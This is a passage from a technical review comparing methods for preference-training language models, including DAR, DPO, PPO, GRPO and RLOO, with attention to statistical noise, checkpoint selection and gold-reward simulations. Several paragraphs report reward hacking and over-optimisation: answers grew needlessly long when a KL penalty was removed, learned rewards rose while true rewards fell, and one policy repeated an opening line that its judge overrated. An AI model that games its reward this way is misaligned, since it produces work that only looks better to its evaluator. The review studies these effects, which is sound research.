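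The changes between the two versions give some idea of how much settings can matter. IPO's helpfulness score rose from 79.7% to 88.2%, and its listed $\beta$ went from 0.1 to 1.0. IPO's other two scores are identical in both versions, so it isn't clear that $\beta$ caused the improvement. PPO's average rose from 73.6% to 78.8% after He and colleagues gave it a separate value model and changed several other settings. Both methods' averages rose by more than the 1.5-point gap between online DPO and GRPO.

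PPO may still have been at a disadvantage in 2026. Its value model started from Qwen2-1.5B instead of the usual full-sized copy of the 7B policy. He and colleagues acknowledge that PPO was sensitive to its settings and uncompetitive in their early experiments. PPO's low score is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned PPO could do.

The learning rates and the number of passes matter more for claims about speed than for final scores. The preference methods had plenty of training, with five passes over the prompts. But He and colleagues report that DAR converged with half as many annotations as those methods needed. DAR's learning rate was twice as high, which could account for some of the difference. The same learning rate can have different effects with different losses, so a fair test of speed would tune each method's rate separately.

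The same problem affects the preliminary test of the second KL penalty. The PPO variants with both penalties used three times PPO's learning rate, took one pass over each batch of answers instead of four, and had their settings selected from 25 combinations instead of 5. Their advantage over PPO could come from any of these differences or from the extra penalty.

### How large a difference chance can produce

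A win rate from 1,000 prompts would have been slightly different with another 1,000. For a win rate $p$ on $N$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 percentage points at a win rate of 85%. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, explains how to get from there to a comparison of two models. The difference between two scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and it must exceed 1.96 of those standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two single runs must therefore differ by about 3.1 points.

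He and colleagues average three runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs. Averaging would also reduce the error from the choice of prompts if each run had its own random sample, but not if all three shared the same prompts. The thresholds below cover both extremes at a win rate of 85%, and leave out any additional variation from training.

| Comparison | No benefit from averaging | Fresh prompts for every run |
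|---|---|---|
| Two methods on one task | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Two methods' means over three tasks | 1.8 points | 1.0 point |

By either standard, DAR's mean is clearly higher than every baseline's. Online DPO and RLOO, which differ by 0.1 points, are indistinguishable, and so are GRPO and SLiC, which differ by 0.6. GRPO's 1.5-point lead over online DPO falls between the two thresholds. TL;DR is the only task on which DAR leads every preference method by a wide margin. DAR's 1.7-point lead over SLiC on helpfulness may or may not be real.

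The 0.34-point gap between DAR and GRPO on harmlessness is far too small to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo would have to judge about 85,000 prompts for each method for a difference that small to be significant. IPO and RLOO are also within a point of DAR on this task.

The spread between seeds doesn't capture all of this uncertainty. Wang points out that rerunning a model on the same questions shows how much its answers vary, but not how its score would change with different questions. IPO's scores vary by only 0.2 to 0.3 points across seeds, whereas using fresh prompts for each run should by itself produce a spread of about a point.

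If two policies answer the same prompts, a paired test could detect smaller differences, because comparing the results prompt by prompt removes variation from prompts that are easy or hard for both. By Wang's rule of thumb, the threshold for two single runs on one task would fall from 3.1 points to about 2.2. He derived the rule from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for an LLM judge's preferences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish these paired differences with their standard errors, because readers can't calculate them from a table of averages.

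The number of comparisons also matters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that $K$ models produce $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the seven online methods here make 21 per task, or 63 over three tasks. Even if all seven were equally good, about three of those pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. DAR's lead on TL;DR is large enough to remain significant after any reasonable correction for this, but a two-point difference picked out of the table is not.

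### The best of ten checkpoints

He and colleagues saved ten checkpoints during each run, and their main table reports the best one. If they used the same test prompts to choose the checkpoint and to calculate its published score, that score will tend to be too high, because a checkpoint can rank first partly by chance.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If several candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high on average by the standard error times the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws the expected maximum is 1.54, so with a standard error of 1.1 points the best checkpoint scores about 1.7 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses a simpler approximation of the expected maximum, $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, for developers who submit several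 checkpoints to Chatbot Arena. With ten checkpoints and the same standard error it gives 2.4 points, which is too high because the approximation is poor for small $N$.

The real inflation is probably below 1.7 points, because some checkpoints are truly better than others and, if they all answer the same prompts, they share part of their error. If He and colleagues averaged the three seeds before choosing the best point on the average curve, the maximum inflation falls to about 1.0 point.

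*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured how much choosing a checkpoint helps. Within a typical training run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points in accuracy. But when checkpoints were chosen by accuracy on one set of maths problems and tested on another, they beat the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Preference training may behave differently, since a policy can get worse late in training by over-optimising. Still, a peak in a training curve is not enough to show that the peak checkpoint is better.

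Every method in the trial benefited from the same kind of selection, so most of the inflation should cancel out. It won't cancel fully if some methods reach their plateau earlier than others, because a method with ten checkpoints on its plateau has ten chances at a lucky score, while one still improving may have only three. With three chances, the expected gain is about 1.0 point instead of 1.7. The difference of 0.8 points is small compared with DAR's lead on TL;DR but more than twice its lead over GRPO on harmlessness.

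*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds that, among models of equal ability, scores near the top of a leaderboard tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. GRPO is the highest of several similar baselines, so selection may have slightly inflated its score, and DAR's true lead over it may be slightly larger than 7.3 points.

### Stability and drift

He and colleagues also present DAR as more stable than the alternatives, but the spread across seeds in the main table gives little support for this. DAR's win rates vary by 0.36 to 0.55 points, depending on the task, and online DPO's by 0.38 to 1.46, but IPO's vary the least. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

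PPO does look unstable in a second experiment with newer models. Its TL;DR win rate varied by 5.76 points across seeds and DAR's by 0.64, a ratio that would seldom arise by chance. This is evidence against the paper's version of PPO, but not against RLOO or GRPO, which varied by less than 2 points on every task.

A more direct test compares DAR with direct alignment optimisation (DAO), a variant that has the same two KL penalties but uses a reinforcement-learning update instead of weighted fine-tuning. DAO's reward rose and then collapsed during training, while DAR's stayed high. He et al. conclude that the weighted loss is crucial to DAR's stability.

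The result is less general than that, because DAO ran with settings chosen for DAR. The penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength $\alpha\beta$, which was only 0.005, compared with 0.04 for GRPO. DAR apparently stays stable with such a weak penalty, perhaps because its weights are capped and it never trains the model to make an answer less likely. DAO might have been stable with a stronger penalty.

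DAR is unstable without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lowering the weight of that penalty, $\alpha$, made its answers longer and raised its measured performance. At an $\alpha$ of zero, the answers became unnecessarily long, and 8% never reached an end marker. He et al. call this reward hacking. The policy was still penalised for moving away from its own recent version, so limiting the size of each step did not prevent the problem from developing over many steps.

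They also plot reward against KL divergence for a range of penalty strengths, and DAR earns more reward than PPO, RLOO and GRPO at the same plotted divergence. However, the horizontal axis shows the blend of the two divergences for DAR and only the divergence from the starting model for the other methods. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, a DAR policy at a divergence of 50 from the starting model and 1 from its recent version is plotted at 5.9, while a baseline equally far from the starting model is plotted at 50. The plot therefore can't show that DAR gets more reward for the same divergence from the starting model. It also includes no online preference methods.

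The trial also does not test He and colleagues' explanation for why online preference methods scored lower. They suggest that these methods explore too little because nothing in them keeps each update stable. Their evidence is the lower win rates, which the weaker labels and lack of tuning could also explain.

### Tests with other models and feedback

The second experiment used Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, Qwen3-32B as the annotator and GPT-5.1 as the judge. DAR averaged 82.6% over the same three tasks, RLOO 76.7%, GRPO 75.2% and PPO 65.0%. DAR came first on every task, again with its largest lead on TL;DR. RLOO and GRPO swapped places, which suggests that their order in the first experiment was partly due to chance or to how well the settings suited the model.

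Together, these experiments are good evidence that DAR was better than the reinforcement-learning baselines as He and colleagues ran them. DAR led the best baseline by about 6 to 7 points on average with two different policies, annotators and judges. The baselines had the same kind of feedback and some tuning. The evidence that DAR beats online preference methods is weaker, because He and colleagues left them out of the second experiment. In the first experiment, DAR beat online DPO by 4.3 points on helpfulness. That is more than sampling error should produce, but better labels might explain it.

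In a third test, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on HelpSteer2, a dataset of helpfulness prompts, using a large reward model trained on human preferences. They evaluated the final checkpoint, which avoids selecting one that scored well by chance. DAR's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate against the starting model was 54.2%, compared with 52.3% for RLOO, 50.5% for GRPO and 49.8% for best-of-four fine-tuning.

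The published standard errors for these scores are 0.14 to 0.23 points. Ordinary win-or-lose verdicts on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the published figures probably leave out much of the sampling error. DAR also scored highest on MT-Bench, with 8.54 to RLOO's 8.41. In the 2025 version, the two methods scored 8.53 and 8.50, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

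This test also leaves out online preference methods, although it was well suited to them. Online DPO could have used the reward model's scores to pick the winner of each pair, so both families would have learned from the same source of feedback.

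## Simulations in which the true judge is known

He and colleagues trained their policies on feedback from one language model, the annotator, and tested them with another, the judge. A method can then score badly because it learned little from the annotator, or because it learned well from an annotator whose preferences differ from the judge's. A simulation rules out the second explanation by treating a strong reward model as the "true" judge and using its scores both to label the training data and to evaluate every policy.

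### How the design works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design because labels from people were expensive. Their true judge, which they called the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher score, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the models trained on its labels. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference in size simulates the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

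Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA used the design to compare alignment algorithms. They describe alignment as a chain that runs from an ideal goal, such as helpfulness, through a measurable substitute, such as annotators' preferences, to a trained model and its evaluation. A benchmark score depends on every link. If the same judge labels the data and scores the results, the experiment tests only how well each algorithm turns the judge's preferences into a policy.

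Their first experiment shows why they wanted a cleaner test than MT-Bench. They trained an 8B model with offline DPO on either real users' prompts or synthetic prompts, with three runs of each. The true judge's scores rose clearly during training, but MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to separate the two conditions. On new user prompts, the policy trained on real prompts had a win rate of 70.5% over the starting model according to the true judge, compared with 67.3% for the policy trained on synthetic prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts the order reversed, with 71.6% for the policy trained on real prompts and 73.3% for the other, so the result can depend on the test prompts even when the true judge is known.

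### The NVIDIA experiment

The main experiment started from supervised fine-tuned Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The true judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, one of the leading reward models at the time. For each of 120,000 user prompts, the starting model generated several answers. The answer the judge scored highest became the preferred answer, and a random one became the rejected answer. Offline methods trained on these pairs, while online methods sampled four new answers to each prompt and received the judge's score for each.

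Sun and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints on 1,024 validation prompts and tested the policies on another 1,024, so the choice of checkpoint did not inflate the test scores. They also tested the policies on AlpacaEval's prompts, using their own judge. They ran each method three times with 8B models, but once with 70B models because of the cost.

The reinforcement-learning method was RLOO, which they implemented through its equivalent preference loss. The online preference method was their own, RPO-bwd. It turns the judge's four scores into probabilities that sum to one, does the same with the policy's implicit rewards, and trains the policy to bring the second set closer to the first. (The "bwd" refers to the backward KL divergence, which measures the mismatch.)

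Suppose the judge's scores are 5.8, 5.6, 5.4 and 5.2, and the method multiplies them by 10 before converting them to probabilities. The target probabilities are then about 86%, 12%, 2% and 0.2%. Before training, the policy's implicit rewards are all zero, so its probabilities are 25% each. An answer's weight in the update is proportional to its target probability minus its policy probability, which is 0.61 for the best answer and −0.13, −0.23 and −0.25 for the others. RLOO's advantages would be 0.40, 0.13, −0.13 and −0.40, so it would also make the second-best answer more likely.

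Sun and colleagues did not test PPO, GRPO or online DPO. The closest method to online DPO in the experiment is online RPO-bwd, because DPO is a special case of RPO-bwd.

The table gives each policy's win rate over its starting model, as a percentage.

| Method | Source of feedback | 8B, test prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, test prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
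| Offline DPO | True judge, fixed answers | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
| Offline RPO-bwd | True judge, fixed answers | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| RLOO | True judge, new answers | 77.9 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 76.1 |
| Online RPO-bwd | True judge, new answers | 78.6 | 77.9 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| RLOO | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 56.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| Online RPO-bwd | Learned reward model | 57.3 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 52.2 |

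### Results with the true judge

With 8B models, RLOO and online RPO-bwd both beat offline DPO by more than seven points on the test prompts. The 0.7-point gap between them is too small to matter, although RPO-bwd has a clearer lead on AlpacaEval's prompts.

At 70B, online RPO-bwd again comes first, but offline DPO beats RLOO. DPO's lead over RLOO is 3.2 points on the test prompts, slightly less than the 3.5 points needed for significance with two independent samples of 1,024 prompts. On AlpacaEval's prompts the lead is 6.1 points, which is harder to attribute to the choice of prompts, though a second training run could still give a different result.

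Offline DPO and RLOO have almost the same average reward on the test prompts, 5.805 and 5.796, but RLOO's policy beat the starting model less often. Reporting average reward alone would hide this difference. For the averages to be so close, RLOO must have tended to win by more or lose by less. This fits the two objectives, since only RLOO learns from the size of each reward.

Several RLOO runs also crashed partway through, while every RPO-bwd run remained stable. This may be because the difference between two probabilities always lies between −1 and 1, whereas RLOO's advantages are unbounded. The online runs at 70B also stopped after at most 250 steps, or 16,000 prompts, because of the cost of computing. RLOO's 70B score may therefore reflect instability and a short run as much as the method's potential. Online RPO-bwd had the same step limit and still beat offline DPO, which had a full pass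 over 120,000 prompts.

Online training helped when the loss stayed the same. At 70B, switching from fixed to new answers raised the score from 77.1% to 85.7% with RPO-bwd and from 76.1% to 78.5% with RLOO's loss. But offline training caught up when Sun and colleagues repeated it in rounds, with new answers from the latest policy each time. After three rounds at 70B, offline RPO-bwd reached 90.3% and online RPO-bwd 90.1%. At 8B, three rounds of offline DPO reached 83.0%, more than either online method did in one round. Each round also reset the reference model to the latest policy, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the original model.

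### When the judge has to be learned

People can't score every new answer, so standard RLHF relies on a learned reward model. Sun and colleagues simulated this by training reward models on preference data for the 120,000 prompts, then rerunning both online methods with these models in place of the true judge.

The advantage of online training disappeared. Both methods won only 57.3% of comparisons with the starting model at 8B and about 53% at 70B, whereas offline DPO, which learned from the same preference data, had won 70.5% and 81.7%. During online training, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell. The researchers' general procedure suggests that they still picked checkpoints by the true judge's validation scores. A developer who relied on the learned reward would have kept training and ended up with a worse policy than the table suggests.

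Whether online methods beat offline ones therefore depends on where the online labels come from. In this experiment, they did when the true judge labelled the new answers, but not when a reward model labelled them instead. Many papers test only the first case, because they use the same reward model to label the training pairs and score the results. A developer who has a fixed set of human preferences and wants to please people is in the second case. Guo and colleagues' online DPO policy, with PaLM 2-L judging its new answers, was closer to the first case than the RLHF baseline was.

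The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Sun and colleagues used a simple recipe for the reward models and left better ones to future work. Their offline data was also unusually good, because the starting model wrote the answers itself and the preferred answer was the best of several. Offline DPO would probably have done worse with a dataset from another model.

In at least one simulation, online training with a learned reward model does win. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) used small language models and four tasks with explicit reward formulas. The first task rewards the number of different nouns in a short text, and the second rewards the number of words used from a list of 30. The third rewards text to which a larger model assigns a higher probability than a smaller one does, and the fourth deducts points for errors in worked arithmetic. PPO and online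 DPO used a fixed reward model trained on 50,000 preferences. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Method | Nouns | Listed words | Model contrast | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, learned reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, learned reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO beats both other methods on every task. This is one of the few direct comparisons of online DPO and PPO in which both use a learned reward model and the true judge is known. But counting nouns is far easier for a reward model to learn than judging answers to open questions, so the result may not carry over to chat.

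Even on these simple tasks, the fixed reward model became less accurate as the policy's answers changed. On some tasks its agreement with the true reward fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Singhal and colleagues then had the true judge label some new pairs during training and updated the reward model on them, which prevented the decline. On the listed-words task, this method needed about 100 new labels to reach a reward that took online DPO 300 when it learned from the new labels alone.

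A much larger simulation also favours keeping the reward model up to date. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B Gemma model at Google DeepMind, using a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro as the true judge. They counted the labels each method used from this judge, as they would count human labels. Standard RLHF, with a reward model trained once on the starting model's answers, needed more than 200,000 labels to match what their best online method achieved with fewer than 20,000. That method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and requested labels for the pairs where the reward model's prediction was least certain.

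Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the new labels, without a reward model, as online DPO does. Their best version did somewhat better than standard RLHF but was not competitive with online RLHF, their simpler method that also updated the reward model. One likely reason is that an updated reward model can score many answers that nobody has labelled, so each label contributes to more updates. However, the researchers put most of their effort into the method they were developing and do not specify which direct losses they tried.

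The strength of the reward model and the policy can also decide which method wins. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, trained a small GPT-2 policy with another GPT-2 model as the true judge. RLHF beat online DPO when it could use the true judge as its reward model but half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO won when the whole policy could learn but RLHF had to use a deliberately weak reward model. RLHF also lost when both the policy and the reward model were weak. The models are tiny by current standards, but the results show that the choice of reward model alone can change which family looks better.

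### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that developers can pick the wrong reward model if they try to avoid these problems by choosing the one that agrees best with the true judge on a test set. Their true judge was a 32B Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. They trained smaller judges on its labels and then used them as annotators for online DPO. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before choosing a story, and others answered immediately.

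At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the true judge more often than the judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judge that answered at once trained the policy that the true judge rated higher at its peak. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the difference. It also has no reinforcement-learning baseline, so it doesn't show whether the judges would rank the same way under RLOO or PPO.

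### How a reward model differs from a person

A reward model's scores never produce circular preferences, as the choices of a group of people can. The scores don't vary through fatigue or inconsistency, and the model can score any number of answers. Some simulations add noise to the labels. Asghari and colleagues drew each label at random with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, but real annotators may not follow that model.

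A more serious problem is that the simulation treats the judge's mistakes as the truth. If a policy starts using a phrase that the judge overrates, the simulation records an improvement. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, 94% of the policy's stories had the same opening line when the true judge rated the policy highest. When they used a different Qwen3 model to compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge, those trained by the judges that answered immediately won only 42 of 80 comparisons, too few to confirm the original ranking.

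The true reward may not match other measures of quality either. Singhal and colleagues found no consistent relation between the true reward on realistic chat prompts and the length-controlled AlpacaEval score. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a gold reward model both to label answers and to compute win rates, but warns that reward-model scores alone are not enough. *PILAF* (2025) and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), which compare ways of choosing the answers to label, also use a single reward model as labeller and judge, in both cases a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters.

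Researchers can check whether a simulation predicts results with people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) introduced a simulator of human feedback and tested it by training some models on real human preferences, having people evaluate them, and comparing the resulting ranking of methods with the simulated one. Sun and colleagues made no such comparison, so their experiment shows which algorithm scores highest under Nemotron's reward model, but not whether people would rank the policies in the same order.

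## Experiments that change one factor at a time

Most of the comparisons so far change several things at once. Other studies try to hold most of the pipeline fixed and change one part. None does this perfectly, but several come close enough to rule out some explanations.

### The 2024 dispute over PPO and DPO

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, even though the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, used PPO. Xu and colleagues asked whether academic versions of PPO were too weak. They started from a standard version and added three improvements, one after another.

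The table gives results on two tasks, dialogue and APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. For dialogue, the policy was Llama-2-7B, and the score comes from a reward model that was not used in training. For APPS, the policy was Code Llama 34B, and the score is the percentage of problems that at least one of five generated programs solved.

| Method | Dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
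|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

The three improvements to PPO hardly changed its dialogue score, but they determined whether it beat iterative DPO on APPS. Standard PPO made the model much worse, and the resulting model solved only about half as many introductory problems as the one trained with iterative DPO. With all three improvements, PPO beat iterative DPO at every difficulty level.

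The effort was somewhat one-sided, since Xu and colleagues mainly tried to improve DPO by changing its data and starting model. Iterative DPO was also handicapped on hard problems. Each training pair needs a correct program and an incorrect one, but the starting model often failed to write a correct one in five attempts. When that happened, the researchers used a solution from the dataset, so the policy hadn't written the preferred answer. On CodeContest, a harder set of problems, PPO raised the 34B model's score from 15.2% to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. A drop that large looks more like a failed training run than the effect of a small disadvantage in the loss function.

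Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which experts compared answers for helpfulness and safety. Offline DPO, starting from a model fine-tuned on safe answers, gave safe answers 71.8% of the time. The researchers ran iterative DPO for four rounds, using a learned reward model as the annotator and the latest policy as the reference model for each new round. The share of safe answers rose to 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, about the same as the 99.6% that PPO reached from the same starting model.

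Iterative DPO did not improve helpfulness. On a scale where the dataset's official model scores zero, offline DPO scored −1.62, iterative DPO finished at −2.96, and PPO reached +4.47. Fresh answers therefore seem to have fixed one of DPO's two problems on this dataset. That conclusion is a little uncertain, because the labels changed along with the answers, from experts' choices to a reward model's.

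*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) cites both Xu and colleagues' paper and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that online training can reach higher scores than offline training, but takes more compute and is less stable. But PPO and offline DPO differ in both the update and the source of the answers.

### How often the policy needs to write new answers

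Researchers at Meta separated these two factors in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They used one copy of the model to write answers and another for training, and varied how often the first copy received the latest weights. It never receives them in offline DPO, and receives them after every training step in online DPO. In what they call semi-online DPO, it receives them every 5 to 100 steps. They also ran GRPO, but only fully online, because they considered its behaviour on older answers poorly understood.

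Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was mathematics, and a program checked each final answer. DPO trained on one right and one wrong answer, each chosen at random, while GRPO trained on all eight answers in a group. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three tests.

| Method | Steps between updates of the writing copy | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
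| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improves only about half as much as the other methods, which differ little from one another. The standard errors are a little over one point on Math500, about half a point on NuminaMath and around five points on AMC23. They appear to come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they leave out variation between training runs. There is no sign that a policy learns more from answers written by its latest version than from those written up to 100 steps earlier.

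The other task was open-ended chat. The policies trained on 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers. DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as its pair. The table gives AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates and Arena-Hard scores, each with two judges.

| Method | Steps between updates | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
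|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never updated | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The gain from fresh answers is much larger here, at 12 to 30 points. Semi-online DPO again does about as well as online DPO on most measures.

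Both experiments change something besides the age of the answers. In the maths runs, the online and semi-online policies periodically updated the reference model, while offline DPO kept it fixed. The chat runs kept it fixed throughout, but offline DPO could go over the same answers about 47 times, because training lasted 1,500 steps and a pass over the prompts took 32. The other methods had new answers on each pass. Repetition may therefore explain some of offline DPO's deficit in chat, but it is a less likely explanation in maths, where the researchers had about 260,000 problems to draw on. Since the gain appears on both tasks and each complication affects only one of them, fresh answers probably help in themselves.

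The Meta researchers describe online DPO and GRPO as comparable, which fits the maths results, where the two differ by less than a point on every test. In chat, online DPO leads by 3.7 to 7.9 points on three of the four measures, and GRPO leads by 3.9 on the other. The 7.9-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, though a second training run might shrink it. Both methods used the same starting model, prompts and reward model, which makes this one of the fairer tests of the update. The results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning is better in general.

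The researchers tested whether GRPO benefits from using every answer in a group by pairing every right answer to a maths problem with every wrong one and averaging the DPO loss over all the pairs. Performance did not change substantially, and adding GRPO's loss to this version made no substantial difference either.

The semi-online result may be the most useful for developers, because it suggests they can run generation and training as separate jobs, as in iterative DPO, and still get most of the benefit of online training.

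### Whether offline data can do as well

*Humanline* questions whether the policy has to write its own training answers. Liu and colleagues make two changes to an existing loss. At regular intervals, they replace the reference model with the version of the policy from just before the latest update. They also limit each token's probability ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. They keep this ratio between 0.22 and 4.48 when computing the loss, so a token outside that range has no effect on the update.

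The experiments tested the changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, GRPO and a third loss, KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. The offline and online runs used the same prompts and reward model, nearly the same method of choosing pairs, and about the same number of training examples. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | DPO, length-controlled | DPO, raw | GRPO, length-controlled | GRPO, raw |
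|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 18.1 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| Offline with humanline changes | 24.8 | 20.2 | 25.2 | 18.1 |
| Online | 25.0 | 23.0 | 25.1 | 18.8 |
| Online with humanline changes | 26.8 | 23.6 | 26.1 | 21.6 |

On the length-controlled measure, the two changes close the gap between offline and online training. With online data they add only one or two points.

The table also closely compares the two families through online DPO and online GRPO, which both learned from two answers per prompt with the same reward model. Their length-controlled win rates differ by 0.1 points. Online DPO has the higher raw win rate but also writes longer answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO can't benefit from the size of the reward with only two answers per prompt.

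Training with the humanline version of offline GRPO took less than a sixth as long as training with online GRPO. The saving could be smaller in practice, because a well-engineered online system would generate answers and train at the same time, which was not done in these runs. The offline answers also came from an existing dataset, and the measured time presumably excludes generating and scoring them.

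Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. When Liu and colleagues left that out, performance was about as poor as with ordinary offline training. Their online runs also updated the reference model whenever the policy wrote new answers, about every 32 steps, while the ordinary offline runs never did. Part of online training's advantage, which is usually attributed to fresh answers, may therefore come from updating the reference model.

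The DPO loss suggests why this could matter. If the reference model is only one update behind the policy, the separation $h$ stays close to zero and every pair keeps a weight near $\beta/2$, however well the policy already ranks it. As with BPO, the policy can also move further from the starting model for the same $\beta$, which may raise its win rate.

In the Meta chat experiment, however, online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin even though the reference model stayed fixed in every run, so a moving reference can't be the whole explanation. The two studies are compatible if fresh answers and a moving reference can each produce some of the same gain.

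The offline data also had to suit the policy being trained. The offline answers used for the 8B results came from another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they were close to on-policy when training began. Answers from Gemma-2-9B worked about as well for that policy. But when Liu and colleagues trained the larger Gemma-2-27B, the source of the answers made a big difference.

| Training of Gemma-2-27B with DPO | Length-controlled | Raw |
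|---|---|---|
| Offline with humanline changes, answers from Llama-3-8B | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline with humanline changes, answers from Gemma-2-9B | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

With the Llama answers, the offline policy was about ten points behind on the length-controlled measure. With the Gemma answers, it caught up on that measure but remained 13 points behind in raw win rate. Liu and colleagues found that the probability of the answers under the starting model is a good predictor of how useful the data is. Pairs in the least probable quarter trained a significantly worse policy than the rest. Selecting data by probability favours answers similar to what the policy would have written, so the results still support using data that is close to on-policy, even if the policy need not write it during training.

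A maths experiment with GRPO gives similar results. Liu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct write 64 times as many answers at a time, 64 times less often. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse. With the humanline changes, it solved 59.3% of test problems after 1,600 steps, the same as fully online GRPO. By contrast, DPO in the Meta experiment did no worse with answers up to 100 steps old. Old answers may reduce DPO's performance less than GRPO's, but the models and training data differ too much between the two experiments for a firm conclusion.

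Liu and colleagues explain their method with prospect theory, an account from behavioural economics of how people misjudge probabilities; for example, they tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. The researchers prove that the clip in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule based on such misjudgements. But the proof assumes that people misjudge the probabilities of a model's outputs in the same way as those of a gamble's outcomes, and the experiments did not measure anyone's perceptions. The changes may help for reasons unrelated to perception, such as the moving reference.

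### Tuning as a factor of its own

Xu and colleagues' results for PPO show that the amount of tuning can change which method wins. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight direct preference losses. They trained models offline with each loss on the same pairs, after the same supervised fine-tuning, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each.

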